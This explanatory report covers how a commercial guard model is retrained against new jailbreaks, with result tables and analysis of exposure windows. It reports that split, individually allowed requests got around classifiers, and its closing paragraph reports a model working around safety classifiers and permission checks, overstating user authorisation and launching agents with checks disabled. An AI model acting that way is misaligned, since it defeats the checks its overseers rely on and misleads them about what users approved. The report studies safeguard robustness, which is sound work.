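*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed record of repeated updates. It describes SESG, a system that has been the main way of updating a commercial guard model since April 2026. The Chinese company Sangfor sells the guard, which has 1.7 billion parameters and checks both requests and answers.

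An update begins when Sangfor's security staff confirm that the guard is missing something. It may be a new jailbreak technique, which they collect from customers, their own testing, recent papers and security forums. It may also be a harmful subject that the guard never learned about, such as requests for help with gambling. These requests are hard to spot because nothing about their wording looks like an attack. SESG therefore also searches live traffic for conversations whose meaning is far from anything in the training data:

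**novelty = the average of (1 − similarity) over the 10 closest training examples**

The system keeps conversations that score above the 99th percentile of the training examples' scores and groups similar ones. When a group reaches 30 conversations, a person decides whether it represents a new kind of harm.

From there, the process is mostly automatic. Language models write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. When the subject is new, such as gambling, the harmless examples cover it too, so that the guard can't succeed by blocking every mention of it. SESG then discards many of the examples that the current guard handles easily. In two of the rounds, training on the difficult examples alone lowered the F1 score by 8 to 9 points, so the easy ones are still useful.

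SESG retrains the guard from its base model each time, using the examples kept from every round so far. It then applies a rule before release, with F1 on a scale of 0 to 100:

**Deploy if F1 on the new threat is at least 95 and F1 on every earlier threat has fallen by no more than 5 points.**

If the score on the new threat is below 90, the system generates new examples. Otherwise, a guard that fails the rule gets an extra stage of reinforcement learning. A threat that fails twice goes to a person.

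An SESG update takes 16 hours, or 24 with the extra stage, including about two hours of human work. Sangfor's manual process took 40 to 90 hours. Ming and colleagues say SESG needs roughly a fifth of the time, but that is the most favourable comparison, 16 hours against 90. In the least favourable, 24 hours against 40, SESG needs 60% of the time.

The table follows six threats through six updates, in the order Sangfor addressed them.

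| Threat | Original guard | Just before its own update | Just after | After all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Dangerous false advice | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

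Each update fixed the threat it was made for, and later updates didn't undo the fix. The test examples came mainly from live traffic and were separate from the training data.

The updates fixed different kinds of error. The original guard caught only 43% of harmful gambling requests, and training raised this to 99%. On role-play, the original guard already caught 97% of harmful requests but also blocked 67% of harmless ones. The role-play update barely changed the share of harmful requests caught, but it cut the share of harmless requests blocked to under 2%. Sangfor counts role-play as a new jailbreak technique, but this update mainly helped users making harmless requests.

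Ming and colleagues also report that their small guard did better than larger ones that had not been updated. Part of this lead comes from differences in policy. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.9 on false claims about territory, but there is little reason to expect a guard from Meta to enforce a rule on that subject. The lead was smaller or absent on attacks that Ming and colleagues reproduced from published papers. On a role-play attack, the updated guard scored 97.1 and the smallest Qwen3Guard, without any update, scored 97.8. On a mathematical attack, the updated guard scored 92.4 and the largest Qwen3Guard, also without an update, scored 91.4. Sangfor's guard did have a clear lead on a classical Chinese attack, scoring 94.0, while the best guard that had not been updated scored 79.4.

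### What stays exposed until someone notices

In the table, the original guard scored 58.0 on requests written in mathematical symbols, and the guard scored 68.7 after five updates. Retraining on other threats helped a little, but the guard was still weak against this one until Sangfor noticed the threat and trained the guard on it.

Some updates also made the guard worse at catching threats that had not yet been noticed. After the second update, on false claims about territory, its score on the published mathematical attack fell from 78.2 to 70.8, slightly below its starting value. In the fifth round, the extra reinforcement learning raised the score on every threat Sangfor had already addressed but lowered the score on mathematical requests from 73.2 to 68.7. The deployment rule couldn't prevent this because it checks only the new threat and those already addressed.

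The guard's general performance held up better, with scores on six public test sets nearly the same or higher after all six updates. The largest temporary loss was about 4 points on OpenAI's moderation data after the gambling update. Later updates recovered most of it, so a developer who compared only the first and last versions would have missed the drop.

The 16 to 24 hours also start only once someone has found the threat. Suppose attackers use a new technique for three weeks before anyone notices (an invented figure). The total exposure is then:

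**With SESG: 504 + 16 = 520 hours**

**With a 90-hour manual update: 504 + 90 = 594 hours**

The update is more than five times faster, but this shortens the period of exposure by only about 12%. Faster retraining helps most when the developer learns of an attack before criminals do, for example from a paper or a bug bounty.

Ming and colleagues compared SESG with AdaptiveGuard, which retrains itself when an input looks unusual. AdaptiveGuard never detected the false claims about territory or the dangerous advice, because they looked like ordinary text. SESG's search for unusual meanings is meant to catch such cases, but it needs at least 30 similar conversations first. Missing that many may be acceptable for gambling but could be far too many for instructions to make a biological weapon, since no update can take back an answer that a user has already received.

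Between April and June 2026, SESG closed 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, which the models that write SESG's examples also handled poorly. SESG handles only single requests or single exchanges, so it can't learn from an attack spread over a long conversation.

Anthropic tries to detect attacks sooner. It keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find new jailbreaks and attacks that span many requests. In an earlier safeguards plan, Anthropic also described running more powerful classifiers offline to identify attempts that the live ones may have missed.

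Keeping records across requests is important because some attacks contain no single request that a classifier should block. The testing company Trajectory Labs got working exploits from Fable 5.1 in four sessions by dividing the work into requests that Anthropic's policy allows and using a weaker model for the critical parts. Retraining the classifier to block those requests would also block programmers who make them for ordinary reasons.

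### Where a separate classifier gives no protection

A classifier protects only the traffic that passes through it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without an activation probe or the guard model that its developer recommends, so they don't need a jailbreak to get past either. Refusal training is part of the weights, so removing it takes some work. A company that hosts an open model can require a classifier, but a customer it blocks can run the same model on their own hardware.

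Open models also reduce what a classifier on a closed model can achieve. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity measures how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools already allow. It gives the example of a model tricked into finding Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. This would have been a severe failure before then, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Similarly, once people can download a model that does a dangerous task well, blocking that task on a closed model mostly inconveniences honest users.

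A closed model has the same gap wherever its developer switches the classifiers off. The 245 Firefox exploits came from such a test, so they show what the model can do without classifiers and are not evidence that Fable 5.1's classifiers failed. A vetted customer whose account has the cybersecurity safeguards removed could misuse that capability, and so could a thief who stole the account. For these users, the developer has to rely on vetting, refusal training and monitoring after the fact.

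The target model can also try to avoid its safeguards without an attacker's help. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases, together with a few in which it started other agents with their permission checks disabled, made up less than 0.01% of the responses monitored. Anthropic found that the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a separate goal of its own. The robustness tests described so far cover only attackers outside the system, so they don't measure how well a classifier works when the model it guards tries to get around it.
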